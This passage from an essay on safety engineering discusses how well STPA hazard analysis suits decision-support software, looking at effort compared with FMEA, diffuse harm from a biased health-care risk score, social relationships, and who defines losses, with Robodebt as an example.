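The evidence is mixed on whether STPA takes less effort than the older methods. Leveson and Thomas say it takes much less, the Stuttgart students took longer with it, and Sulaman and colleagues noticed no major difference. All three could be right, because the work STPA saves depends on the size of the system. An analyst using STPA can stop investigating a cause once she has found an effective remedy, whereas FMEA starts by listing every failure of every part. This difference saves more work on a spacecraft than in a two-hour exercise. A hospital with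 hundreds of alerts could save more work by analysing the blocking mechanism once and then considering only what is different about each pair of drugs.

### Slow and widely spread harm

STPA works most naturally when an identifiable action puts the system into a dangerous state, as when software shuts off an engine. With the health-care score that predicted cost, however, each patient's result looked reasonable by itself, and a patient who missed the programme might have become ill anyway. The hazard was visible only when thousands of patients were compared.

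An analyst can still list "Black patients must be sicker than white patients to get the same help" as a hazard. The matching constraint would require the hospital to compare the health of patients with equal scores, which would provide the missing feedback. But she has to suspect the problem first, and the diagram of a hospital ranking its patients might not lead her to suspect it.

Leveson and her colleagues have long wanted to cover social systems. *An STPA Primer* (2013) marked its part on management and social systems as incomplete, and the 2018 handbook has a full chapter on organizational and social analysis. Rismani and colleagues still think STPA is limited because it describes every relationship as control and feedback. Two doctors who reach a decision together do not control each other in any simple sense, and neither do colleagues who gradually copy one another's habit of trusting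 a score.

People also disagree about what counts as a loss. Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, but a welfare agency may consider a wrongly paid benefit worse than a wrongly refused one. Leveson and Thomas allow any stakeholder's loss to count, but say management, government regulations or customers may define the list. With decision support, the customer is usually the hospital or agency that buys the software. Analysts of Robodebt who used only the department's list of losses could have followed all four steps correctly and concluded that the main hazard was uncollected debt.
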